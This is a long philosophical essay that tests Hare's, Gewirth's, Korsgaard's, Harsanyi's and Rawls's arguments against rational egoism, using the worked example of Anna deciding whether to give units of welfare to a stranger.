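A goalkeeper can agree that the striker has good reason to shoot low to the left, and that anyone in the striker's position would too. She still doesn't want the striker to shoot there, and she has no reason to help. Korsgaard compares agent-relative reasons to personal property. The same law of ownership can apply to everyone without giving me a share in your house.

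Consistency alone therefore doesn't require Anna to care about the stranger's welfare because she cares about her own. That conclusion needs another premise. Hare, Gewirth and Korsgaard each add one, and the success of each argument depends on the premise added.

### Hare on the word "ought"

Hare's extra premise is about moral language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that moral judgments are essentially prescriptive and universalizable, a view known as universal prescriptivism. Because they are prescriptive, "Anna ought to give" entails the imperative "Let Anna give", which nobody sincerely accepts without an overriding desire that she give. Universalizability means that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case exactly like it, whoever the people are.

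In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare illustrated the argument with a story adapted from a parable in Matthew's Gospel. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. B would like to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he must also say that C ought to imprison him, and so he must want C to do it. He doesn't, so he can't sincerely make the judgment about A. C need not exist, since B only has to consider what he would prescribe if he were in A's position. Hare stressed that the argument doesn't depend on B's fear of C, who might never find out how B treated A, so it also applies to secret acts.

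The goalkeeper doesn't want the striker to shoot, but she grants that the striker has reason to. On Hare's account, B can't take the same attitude, because he can't grant that C ought to imprison him without wanting to go to prison.

Universalizability would achieve little without this second feature. Hare imagined a man who thinks that white people may oppress black people. This principle contains no names, so it is universal. Hare then supposed that a new infectious disease turns white skin black and black skin white. If the man would abandon his principle if he caught the disease, he never really wanted everyone to follow it.

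The debtor argument rules out some judgments but doesn't determine how much anyone's interests weigh. Hare meant his later book *Moral Thinking* (1981) to supply the weights. Elstein (2013) explains how in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a defence of Hare. To apply the argument to Anna, suppose she wants to keep her 3 units with a strength of 3, and the stranger wants her to give them up with a strength of 10.

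1. Anna judges that she ought to keep her units. Since the judgment is prescriptive, it expresses her preference, of strength 3, for keeping.
2. Since it is also universalizable, she must make the same judgment about a reversed case, in which she has the stranger's place and all his desires while somebody else has hers. So she prefers, with strength 3, that the other person keep the units there too.
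3. *(Disputed.)* If she fully knows what it is like to be the stranger, she acquires a preference as strong as his about what should happen to her in his place. So she also prefers, with strength 10, that the other person give.
4. Both preferences are now Anna's own, and they concern the same imagined case. She settles the conflict as she would any conflict among her desires, and the stronger one wins.
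5. She therefore can't prescribe keeping in the reversed case, and must withdraw her judgment that she ought to keep in the actual one.

If the stranger wanted the gift with a strength of only 2, her preference, with a strength of 3, would outweigh his and her judgment would stand. The argument thus gives his preferences the same weight as hers.

J. L. Mackie had complained that Hare's earlier book put too much into universalizability. As Elstein explains, Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization. In the first, we ignore who is who. In the second, we imagine ourselves in other people's places with our own tastes, and in the third we imagine having their tastes too. A woman who loves cold water might recommend pushing people into lakes until she reaches the third stage and has to imagine hating it. Mackie thought that utilitarianism follows only from the third stage, but that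 only the first could be part of what "ought" means. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare included only the first stage in universalizability and got the third from step 3, which Allan Gibbard named "conditional reflection".

### Adding up several people's preferences

Step 4 compares two preferences at a time, and Ingmar Persson pointed out that this causes a problem when more than two people are involved. Suppose Anna could give up 3 units to give ten strangers 1 unit each. Whichever stranger she imagines being, her preference of 3 outweighs his preference of 1. Her judgment that she ought to keep her units therefore passes all ten tests, although the strangers' preferences add up to 10.

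To solve this, Elstein applies the steps in a different order. Anna first acquires each stranger's preference about the case in which she is that stranger, and then universalizes each preference back to the actual case. She now has ten preferences of strength 1 for giving and one of strength 3 for keeping, all about the same situation, so giving outweighs keeping. Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that only moral judgments, not preferences, are universalizable. Elstein replies that when Anna counts a preference in her moral thinking, she treats it as a moral reason, and moral reasons must hold in every similar case.

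Rabinowicz and Bert Strömberg had earlier proposed another repair. Anna starts with different preferences about the imagined cases and changes them as little as possible until they are all the same. If we treat the preferences as coordinates of a point and measure the change by straight-line distance, she ends up with the average of everyone's preferences, which gives the same verdict as adding them up. If we instead measure the change by adding the sizes of the separate adjustments, she ends up with the median preference, which can give a different verdict. In the table, positive numbers are preferences for giving and negative numbers are preferences for keeping.

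| Preferences | Sum | Least straight-line change | Least total adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna −3, one stranger +10 | +7: give | +3.5: give | anything from −3 to +10: no verdict |
| Anna −3, ten strangers +1 each | +7: give | +0.64: give | +1: give |
| Anna −3, her sister −3, one stranger +10 | +4: give | +1.33: give | −3: keep |

In the last row, the gift would also leave Anna's sister 3 units worse off. Equal weight still favours giving, but the second measure favours keeping, and would do so even if the stranger's preference had a strength of 1,000. Elstein defends the first measure by pointing out that when our own desires conflict, we weigh them in proportion to their strength. That seems right for a single person's desires, but an opponent of equal weight will ask why we should settle conflicts between people the same way, and neither measure provides a reason.

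### Does knowing a preference mean sharing it?

Hare thought step 3 followed from what it is to understand somebody's situation. The idea is plausible for severe pain. If Anna says that she knows exactly what the stranger's migraine is like but wouldn't mind having one herself, we may doubt that she knows.

It is less plausible for other desires. Anna may know that if she became a compulsive gambler she would desperately want her friends to lend her money, and hope now that they would refuse. She understands the desire but doesn't endorse it. Hare answered that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of someone's situation as possibly *mine* already involves giving weight to what that person wants there.

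The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with the example of Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. Imagining being Napoleon may leave me with mixed feelings about the battle, but Hare held that I must go further and prescribe, other things being equal, that Napoleon get what he wants in the case where I am Napoleon. But if my being Napoleon were a genuine possibility, it is hard to see how logic could dictate my attitude to it, since I can take whatever attitude I like to other possibilities.

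Zeno Vendler doubted that there is a second situation. If the reversed case has exactly the same universal properties as the actual one, Anna may just be imagining the actual case from the stranger's point of view. All the preferences would then be about the same situation, which would avoid the problem of adding up preferences about different ones. But Elstein observes that universalizability would then play no part in the argument, and Vendler has to assume that morality is indifferent between points of view. Someone trying to derive equal concern can't start from that assumption.

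Daskal (2019), who supports the general approach, defends only a restricted version of the argument in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*. This version places important constraints on moral judgments but doesn't lead to utilitarianism on its own.

### The fanatic and the amoralist

In *Freedom and Reason* Hare admitted that a "fanatic" could escape his argument. Someone who believes strongly enough that debtors deserve a hard time might be willing to go to prison himself if he were a debtor. He could then prescribe prison for all debtors without inconsistency. Hare thought very few people would take this position once they had thought it through.

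In *Moral Thinking*, Hare hoped to block the fanatic's escape by treating an ideal as one more preference, with no weight beyond its strength. If a fanatic's preference for imprisoning a debtor has a strength of 3 and the debtor's preference for staying free has a strength of 10, the debtor's preference wins. A fanatic who insists on his ideal anyway is giving his own preferences extra weight. But a fanatic whose ideal had a strength of 11 would win, and so might a large group of people with milder ideals.

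The same feature separates Hare's conclusion from rational benevolence, which is about welfare. Suppose ten people disapprove of charity, and each prefers with a strength of 1 that Anna keep her units. They will never learn what she did, so on a hedonist account of welfare her gift can't harm them. She should give if we count welfare, because 10 is more than 3, but she should keep her units if we count all preferences, because 3 plus 10 is more than 10. Hare sometimes wrote as if only people's interests counted, but he left the question of which preferences to include as "unfinished business".

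Hare also deliberately allowed that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgments. If B decides to imprison A without claiming that he ought to, Hare has no argument against him. This matters a great deal for rational egoism because it is a view about what agents have reason to do. Anna can say that she has most reason to keep her units without using "ought" in its moral sense. Hare's argument is more awkward for ethical egoists, who on his account would have to want other people to pursue their own interests even when this conflicts with the egoists' interests.

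Elstein thinks Hare's main mistake was to base universalizability on the meaning of words. A person could always use slightly different words with slightly different rules, and ask why she should prefer the moral ones. Following Kant, Elstein argues that universalizability is an unavoidable condition of acting. If he is right, Anna can't opt out of having universal reasons. But an egoist's reasons are already universal. To refute her egoism, we would also need to show that she must *want* everyone to act on their reasons, but the goalkeeper doesn't seem irrational for hoping that the striker makes a mistake.

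### Gewirth on what every agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth began with action, which even an amoralist, who never makes moral judgments, can't avoid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarizes his argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. I act for purposes that I want to achieve, and so regard as good.
2. Freedom and well-being are generally necessary for acting successfully, whatever my purposes are. So I must regard them as necessary goods.
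3. *(Disputed.)* So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought at least not to take them away.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes to achieve.
5. Every other agent satisfies the same condition. So I must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth used "well-being" to mean what a person generally needs to act successfully, which is narrower than welfare. He called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people her actions affect as well as her own. He argued that accepting such rights is "dialectically necessary". Beyleveld (2012) explains this as meaning that an agent who thinks she may violate the principle contradicts the fact that she is an agent. Gewirth did not try to prove that the rights exist independently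 of what agents think.

Step 4 is stronger than it may look. Suppose Anna claims the right because she is unusually intelligent, and denies it to people who aren't. If she were less intelligent, she would still have purposes and still need her freedom, so by Gewirth's reasoning she would still have to claim the right. Her claim therefore can't depend on her intelligence, and the same reply works for any other special quality she might cite.

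The problem comes earlier, in step 3, because "I need it" doesn't seem to entail "you ought to let me have it". Suppose two people are in the sea after a shipwreck and there is only one lifebelt. Each must regard it as necessary and has a reason to grab it, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go.

The result depends on which judgment Anna generalizes. If she begins with "everyone ought to leave Anna's freedom alone", replacing her name with "any agent" gives the stranger the same protection. If she begins with "Anna ought to defend Anna's freedom", the same replacement implies only that each agent ought to defend their own. The first judgment already places a demand on other people. An egoist will make only the second, so she never claims a right that she would have to extend to anyone else.

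Gewirth thought Anna couldn't deny that other people ought to leave her freedom alone. If she denies this, she accepts that they may take her freedom away, and he held that she can't accept that while also holding that she *must* have it. But she can consistently hold both, because the "must" is about her own reasons and the "may" is about other people's. Similarly, it is consistent to say that a goalkeeper must stop the ball and that the striker may shoot.

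### Beyleveld's defence

Gewirth's most persistent defender is the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, Beyleveld (1991) reconstructs Gewirth's argument, classifies all the criticisms it had received, and attributes most of the resistance to misunderstandings of its method.

Andrew Chitty raised a version of the lifebelt objection. He argued that Anna claims her right on prudential grounds, so the claim holds only relative to her, as the person deliberating, and doesn't commit her to granting the right to others. In *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, Beyleveld and Bos (2009) reply that her prudential grounds have force because an agent has to reason instrumentally. If Anna didn't accept that she should take the necessary means to her ends, she wouldn't be acting for purposes at all. Beyleveld and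 Bos conclude that her claim rests on what any agent must accept, and that this logical requirement takes priority over prudence, so Anna has to grant the right to other agents whether or not doing so is prudent.

This is the best reply available, because it explains why Anna can't treat her concern for her own freedom as a mere taste. She and the stranger each have this concern because they are agents. But it is still unclear what she has to grant him. She can agree that every agent must think they ought to defend their own freedom, and that the stranger therefore ought to defend his, even against her. She has a duty to *him* only if each agent must treat every other agent's necessary commitments as her own. Beyleveld believes this too follows from being an agent. To an egoist, it looks like the move from the first way of generalizing to the second, a move that consistency didn't justify.

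Even if the argument works, it shows that agents have equal rights, not that their welfare should be given equal weight. When Anna keeps her 3 units, she doesn't interfere with anybody. Gewirth's principle also requires people to protect one another in some circumstances, so it might require her to give if the stranger's 10 units were a medicine he needed to survive. If they were a much better holiday, she would violate no right by keeping hers, although the numbers are the same. The argument also grants rights to agents because they are agents, so a creature that can suffer but can't act for purposes would need some other protection, whereas Sidgwick's principle already covers it.

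### Korsgaard on reasons that nobody owns

Korsgaard agrees with the critics of Gewirth, and makes the same criticism of Nagel's early argument for altruism. She adds that even if consistency did force me to value your humanity, it would show only that I owe it to *myself* to treat you well. It wouldn't show that I owe anything to you. She therefore attacks the idea behind the objection, that a reason is a kind of private property. *The Sources of Normativity* contains an argument along these lines:

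1. People can reflect on their impulses, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. A reason is a requirement that someone lays down and that someone can follow or break. When Anna acts on her own reasons, her thinking self lays down the requirement and her acting self has to follow it.
3. No such requirement can be private in principle. If Anna can bind herself by it, she must be able to bind another person in the same way.
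4. *(Disputed.)* So other people's reasons can bind Anna just as her own do. She doesn't need a special reason to take them into account, and would need one to ignore them.
5. The stranger's need therefore gives her a reason to help.

Korsgaard bases step 3 on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose someone says "S" whenever she has a certain sensation, which she can't identify or describe in any other way. She can never be wrong, because whatever makes her feel like saying "S" counts as S. But a word has meaning only if someone could misuse it, so "S" means nothing. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar, since a requirement can't bind someone who can't break it.

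Korsgaard supports step 4 with examples of how hard it is to shut other people out. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an explanation. In another example, a student asks a teacher for a meeting, but the teacher has to finish a letter and go home, so they agree on three o'clock the next day. Korsgaard thinks they have reasoned together and reached one decision. If all reasons were private, each would have to consult their own reasons separately and announce a result, and repeat this until their results happened to match.

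An egoist can say that these examples show only how susceptible we are to pressure from others. Korsgaard answers by returning to the tormentor, whose victim asks how he would like the same treatment. He might reply that it would be terrible for *him*, because he is himself. Korsgaard thinks that he can't really hear the question that way, because to understand his victim's words at all, he must recognise that she is someone, just as he is.

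That seems too quick, because an egoist never denied that other people are someone. The analogy with language also supports less than step 4 requires. Wittgenstein's argument rules out a language that nobody else *could* learn, but as Korsgaard herself notes, it doesn't rule out a personal language that only one person happens to speak. The corresponding conclusion about reasons is that Anna must be able to explain hers to others, and an egoist can do that. Two people haggling over a house may understand each other's reasons completely, and even point out considerations the other has missed, while the buyer still wants a low price and the seller a high one. Their reasons are public in the sense that each can understand the other's, but they don't share them in the sense of having the same aim.

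### What the egoist has to give up

Korsgaard has a better argument in "The Reasons We Can Share". Suppose I have an agent-relative reason to climb Kilimanjaro but stay at home. You may think me irrational, but you have no grounds for complaint, because my failure is none of your business. Now suppose I twist your arm. If my reason not to hurt you were also just mine, then my hurting you would be none of your business either. That is absurd, so Korsgaard concludes that the reason must belong to both of us.

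A consistent egoist can accept the absurd consequence. She can dislike having her arm twisted, fight back and call the police, but she can't complain that the other person ignored a reason that her pain gave him. Few people could give up such complaints in practice, which makes egoism harder to hold, though not incoherent. The argument is most convincing about injuries. It is much less obvious that the stranger could complain of being wronged if Anna keeps her units, since he has no prior claim to them.

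Korsgaard extends shared reasons to personal projects, which Nagel had come to regard as agent-relative. A climber asked why she climbs will usually mention the views or the challenge of overcoming fear, and other people can see the point of these things. Someone who hopes to write a good book on Kant's ethics thinks such a book would be worth having, whoever wrote it, and also wants to be its author. Other people can agree that the book would be worth having even if they have no reason to care whether she writes it. If Korsgaard is right, much of what looks like private ambition can give reasons to others.

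However, the reasons it gives them have no definite weight, so it doesn't imply that Anna should give if the stranger would gain 3.1 units but keep if he would gain 2.9. Korsgaard denies that we can add up different people's reasons, and nobody can act on everyone's, so she doesn't think we have a duty to promote every project. She thinks we should help those who are near us and in immediate need. She includes animals, because their cries express pain and aren't mere noise to us, so her view covers many creatures that can never return a favour.

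de Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard’s Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, thinks that critics have been right to reject the argument from the publicity of reasons. He finds a different argument in one of Korsgaard's early papers and in her later work, which he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency, and which doesn't depend on Wittgenstein. If being an agent is enough to make Anna's own humanity valuable, it is enough to make the stranger's valuable too. An egoist will then ask whether Anna has to regard her humanity as valuable, or only as valuable *to her*.

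## Choosing without knowing who one will be

An egoist can understand everybody's reasons and still act only on her own, because she knows which person she is. In another family of arguments, she is still self-interested but does not know which person she is. If Anna chose between keeping and giving before learning whether she was Anna or the stranger, she would have a selfish interest in how both fared.

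The economist John Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on this idea in 1953, and in 1955 he gave a separate argument that doesn't depend on it. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue against utilitarianism.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a badly paid official. The preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one if he compared the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying every position in each.

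Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, tells an agent to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If a society has *n* members with utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, and the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, her expected utility is

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

This is the average utility in the society. An observer who cares only about how she will fare therefore chooses whatever makes the average highest. If the number of people is fixed, this choice also gives the highest total. If the number can change, the choice with the highest average may not have the highest total. Harsanyi preferred to maximize the average, whereas Sidgwick had preferred the total.

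Suppose for now that utility and welfare are the same thing. An observer with an even chance of being Anna or the stranger expects 1.5 units if Anna keeps (half of 3) and 5 units if she gives (half of 10). Giving still has the higher expected value if the stranger would gain 3.1 units (1.55 against 1.5), but keeping does if he would gain only 2 (1.5 against 1). These are the same choices one would make by weighing both people's welfare equally. They don't depend on anyone finding out about the gift, or on the stranger being able to repay it.

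As in Hare's argument, taking someone's place includes taking on their tastes. To compare one person's satisfaction with another's, Harsanyi argues that once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, we may assume that other people react much as we do. He calls this the similarity postulate. No observation could confirm it, but he points out that we make the same assumption when we believe that other people are conscious at all.

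The observer's self-interest doesn't settle whose lives are in the lottery or which preferences count. If the lottery leaves out animals, the observer has no chance of being one and gives their welfare no weight. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy and malice from the utilities he adds up because he thinks morality rests on goodwill towards others. A purely self-interested observer who might turn out to be a sadist would have no reason to exclude them.

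Harsanyi didn't think morality requires Anna to give whenever the stranger would gain more than she would lose. He asked the observer to choose between moral codes, and he thought people value being free from very demanding ones. A code that leaves some gifts optional might therefore produce a higher average than one that makes them all compulsory. The observer would then give everyone equal weight when choosing the code, but the code itself might let Anna keep her 3 units.

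### Rawls's rule

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing, from behind a "veil of ignorance", the principles that will govern their society's institutions. They want to advance their own interests but don't know their social position, talents or what their particular interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this as Rawls's account of the moral point of view on questions of justice. He thought people in this position would follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst possible result is best.

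Suppose policy A would give three people 9, 9 and 0 units, and policy B would give them 5 each. The averages are 6 and 5, so Harsanyi's observer chooses A. The worst positions are 0 and 5, so maximin selects B.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacks the maximin rule with an example about two jobs. A New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires her to fly there the next day. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin she must take the dull job, however safe the flight is and however much she wants to go. He gives similar moral examples. In one, there is only enough of an antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, and Rawls's approach favours a patient with terminal cancer, who would gain a few months, over one who would return to normal health.

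Rawls granted that if people behind the veil used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objected to using probabilities that aren't based on evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid them. If someone is offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, her choice shows which result she treats as at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi saw no justification for maximin, because someone who follows it acts as if the worst result were almost certain.

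These are strong objections to using maximin everywhere, but Rawls claimed only that it suits special situations, such as a single choice that will settle the course of one's whole life. Rejecting maximin also doesn't commit us to maximizing average welfare. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an intermediate view, weight-ranked utilitarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Her view also assumes that we should reason as if we had an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that this assumption is untenable. *What is the general Welfare* (2025) reports a broader doubt about both Harsanyi and Rawls. Each said that all rational people would accept his principle, but critics have asked how anyone could know that.

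Rawls meant maximin for institutions, but we can apply it to Anna's gift. Suppose she would have 20 units if she keeps and 17 if she gives, while the stranger already has 50. Under maximin, she should keep, even if her gift would bring him another 1,000. Self-interest and ignorance therefore lead to equal weight only if we add a particular attitude to risk.

### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi proved a result that needs no veil. It has three assumptions:

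- Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, she can rank any two lotteries, her rankings are consistent, and mixing the same chance of some third result into two lotteries doesn't change which she prefers.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. (They can also be the moral preferences of a single person who is judging what would be best for everyone.)
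- Society respects unanimity. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, and somebody finds it better, then society prefers it. If everyone is indifferent, so is society.

It follows that social utility *W* is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with every weight positive:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof for two people in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Applied to Anna and the stranger, the proof goes roughly like this.

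1. Give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. An outcome has a utility of 0.6 for Anna if she is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst.
2. Let *W*(*x*, *y*) be the social utility when Anna is at *x* and the stranger is at *y*, and set *W*(0, 0) at 0.
3. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads puts Anna at *x* and the stranger at *y*, and tails leaves both at 0. In the second, heads puts Anna at *x* and leaves the stranger at 0, and tails leaves Anna at 0 and puts the stranger at *y*.
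4. Anna has an even chance of *x* or 0 in both tosses, and the stranger has an even chance of *y* or 0 in both. Each is indifferent, so society must be too.
5. Society maximizes expected utility, so ½*W*(*x*, *y*) = ½*W*(*x*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *y*). Doubling both sides gives *W*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*x*, 0) + *W*(0, *y*).
6. While the stranger stays at 0, only Anna is affected, so society has to agree with her about lotteries. She is indifferent between *x* for certain and a probability *x* of her best outcome, so *W*(*x*, 0) = *x* × *W*(1, 0). The same holds for the stranger.
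7. If we call *W*(1, 0) *a* and *W*(0, 1) *b*, then *W*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by*.

Step 3 introduces the addition by replacing benefits to both people with an even chance of benefiting one or the other. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Anna can occur with any outcome for the stranger, an assumption Harsanyi didn't state explicitly until 1992.

The proof doesn't require *a* to equal *b*. Suppose we can measure both people's utility in the same units, and society counts each of Anna's units at 1 and each of the stranger's at 0.2. These weights satisfy all three assumptions and rank keeping (3) above giving (2). Setting both coefficients to 1 doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the scales are arbitrary. If we measured Anna's utility from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, her coefficient would fall to a hundredth of its previous value and no ranking would change.

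Equal weights require a common unit and a further assumption of symmetry. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Harsanyi's 1977 essay has a fourth axiom for the same purpose, which he explains as "different individuals should be treated equally". Equal treatment is therefore assumed as an axiom, whereas an egoist would want an argument for it. The theorem also constrains only the social ranking, so Anna's own preferences can satisfy the first assumption while giving the stranger no weight.

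Recent work has relaxed the assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when unanimity is violated only slightly, the social ranking is still close to a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) is part of the research on combining the preferences of people who can't rank every pair of lotteries.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, tries to supply the missing weights. His central requirement is that society defers to a person when only that person's outcome is at stake. Given some technical conditions, social utility must then be a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their concern for others can affect only the weights. Adding that concern to the sum would risk counting some people's welfare twice. With further assumptions, the ratio between two people's weights is the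 geometric mean of the ratios that each member of society would choose.

Mori's method can produce unequal weights. Suppose Anna counts the stranger half as much as herself, while he counts himself eight times as much as he counts her. In a society of two, the stranger's weight relative to Anna's is √(0.5 × 8) = 2, so the more selfish person counts twice as much. The weights are equal only if the two are equally selfish.

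### What the utilities measure

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection to both of Harsanyi's results. Both use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we construct from preferences between lotteries, as in step 1 of the proof, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare. A person's utility must be higher whenever her welfare is, but it need not rise in proportion.

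Suppose the numbers in policies A and B are amounts of welfare, and everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. People with this utility function are cautious, and would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Expected utility theory permits this caution. The observer's expected utility is now 2 under policy A (the average of 3, 3 and 0) and about 2.24 under policy B, so she chooses B.

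| Rule for choosing | Policy A (9, 9, 0) | Policy B (5, 5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 6 | 5 | A |
| Worst position | 0 | 5 | B |
| Average of square roots | 2 | 2.24 | B |

Adding up the square roots of people's welfare leads to prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off, so it doesn't give everyone's gains equal weight. Suppose Anna would have 4 units of welfare if she keeps and 1 if she gives, while the stranger would rise from 90 to 100 if she gives. Giving would lower her utility by 1 and raise his by only about 0.5, so on this view she should keep, even though he would gain 10 units of welfare and she would lose only 3.

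Harsanyi answered that these utilities measure how much things matter to people. On this view, if a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning the money must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car. But he may just enjoy long shots, and Sen argued that such utilities can predict what people choose without measuring how well their lives go.

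Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen about what the theorem proves on its own. To reach utilitarianism, they consider adding Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. This seems implausible at first, since it implies that betting one's entire welfare on double or nothing at even odds is no worse than declining the bet. They defend it indirectly, arguing that impartiality requires everyone's utility to depend on welfare in the same way. The same attitude to risk must then be correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice. This gives us a reason to prefer neutrality if we must choose a single attitude, but a cautious person might fairly ask why symmetry should matter so much.

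Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one definite quantity. Comparing amounts of well-being was like asking whether one box is twice the size of another without saying whether size means height or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi picked one way of making the word precise, and he didn't confuse utility with some other definite measure of welfare, because there wasn't one.

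This defends Harsanyi's description of his conclusion as utilitarian, but it makes equal concern harder to derive. There are other ways to define a unit of welfare, such as the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice. If no definition is uniquely correct, "an equal gain for anyone" has no definite meaning until we choose one, and the choice could determine whether the stranger's gain is larger than Anna's loss.

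### Fairness between people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to society's choices. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from a medicine, but there is only one dose. Giving it to the first patient is as good as giving it to the second, so a society that maximizes expected utility must be indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

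Harsanyi doubted that randomizing makes things fairer, and added that birth was already a great lottery in which each child had an equal chance of being anyone. But we need not accept that description of birth, and it would be little comfort to the second patient. A better reply is to count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a chance is itself bad for the patient, then losing a coin toss and being ignored are different outcomes, and preferring the toss breaks no axiom. However, what happens to a person then depends partly on how it came about, so we can't combine people's outcomes as freely as the proof requires.

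An egalitarian can object to the proof at step 4. If *x* and *y* are equal, the first coin toss always leaves Anna and the stranger equally well off, while the second always leaves one of them better off than the other. Each person faces the same odds either way, but someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first toss. Greaves mentions this as a principled reason for rejecting the unanimity assumption.

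Neither objection helps an egoist, since people who care about fairness and equality also deny that only Anna's welfare matters. But both objections make it harder to claim that any rational and impartial person must give equal weight to equal gains.

### Anna knows who she is

The main difficulty, as Scott Alexander points out in *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, is that there is no veil of ignorance. His example is a king who knows that he is king and wants to go on oppressing people. Anna likewise knows who she is.

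We can see how much the ignorance contributes by varying it. Suppose the observer has a probability *q* of being the stranger and 1 − *q* of being Anna. If Anna's cost is *c* and the stranger's gain is *g*, the observer wants Anna to give when *q* × *g* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*. She therefore acts as if the stranger had a welfare weight of

*w* = *q* / (1 − *q*)

| Chance of being the stranger | Stranger's weight | Gain needed (Anna's cost is 3) |
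|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | above 3 |
| 25% | 1/3 | above 9 |
| 10% | 1/9 | above 27 |
| 0% | 0 | no gain is enough |

The observer is equally selfish in every row. The stranger's weight is 1 only because we gave the observer the same chance of being either person, and it drops to 0 once she knows she is Anna. The argument gets equal weight by assuming equal probabilities, and someone who knows who she is has no evidence for those probabilities.

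Sometimes people really don't know which position they will occupy. If Anna and the stranger were about to draw lots for their roles, each would have a selfish reason to sign an enforceable agreement requiring whoever got Anna's role to give. But Anna already knows a great deal about herself, including her country, her health and her species, so she has no selfish reason to insure against being somebody she knows she isn't.

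Agreement among people who do know their positions can turn out very differently. Alexander imagines a hundred men, ranked by strength, who can make binding promises not to oppress anyone weaker. The strongest gains nothing by promising. The second strongest wants protection only from the strongest, so once the strongest refuses, he won't promise either. The same reasoning applies down the ranks until almost nobody has a reason to promise.

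Harsanyi thinks Anna should care now about what she would have chosen in ignorance because the choice shows what she would judge to be morally best. He thinks each person has two sets of preferences: personal ones, which usually favour themselves and those close to them, and moral ones, which by definition give everyone's interests the same weight. The veil helps Anna work out her moral preferences. This is useful if she already wants to act morally, because it turns a vague demand for impartiality into a calculation. But if she doesn't, she can accept the whole calculation and still act on her personal preferences.

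In a footnote to his review of Rawls, Harsanyi allowed that the equal chances might express a "purely moral principle" of giving everyone's interests the same initial weight. He ended his 1977 essay by denying that rationality entails a commitment to humanitarian morality. He thought rational argument could establish only conditional claims about what you should do if, for example, you want to act as an impartially sympathetic observer would approve. So by his account, an egoist who rejects benevolence need not be irrational.

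Another answer is that the veil is a fair procedure, so Anna should abide by its result. Rawls hides people's positions from them to stop them bending the rules in their own favour. But Anna never took part in the procedure. Suppose she would gladly have agreed, before a lottery draw, to split any prize with a friend. If they made the agreement and she wins, she owes the friend half. If the idea never came up, she breaks no promise by keeping it all. What she would have agreed to matters only if she ought to treat people as a fair agreement would have treated them, and an egoist denies that she ought to. (Updateless decision theory offers a different answer, on which a rational agent follows the plan she would have chosen before learning her situation.)

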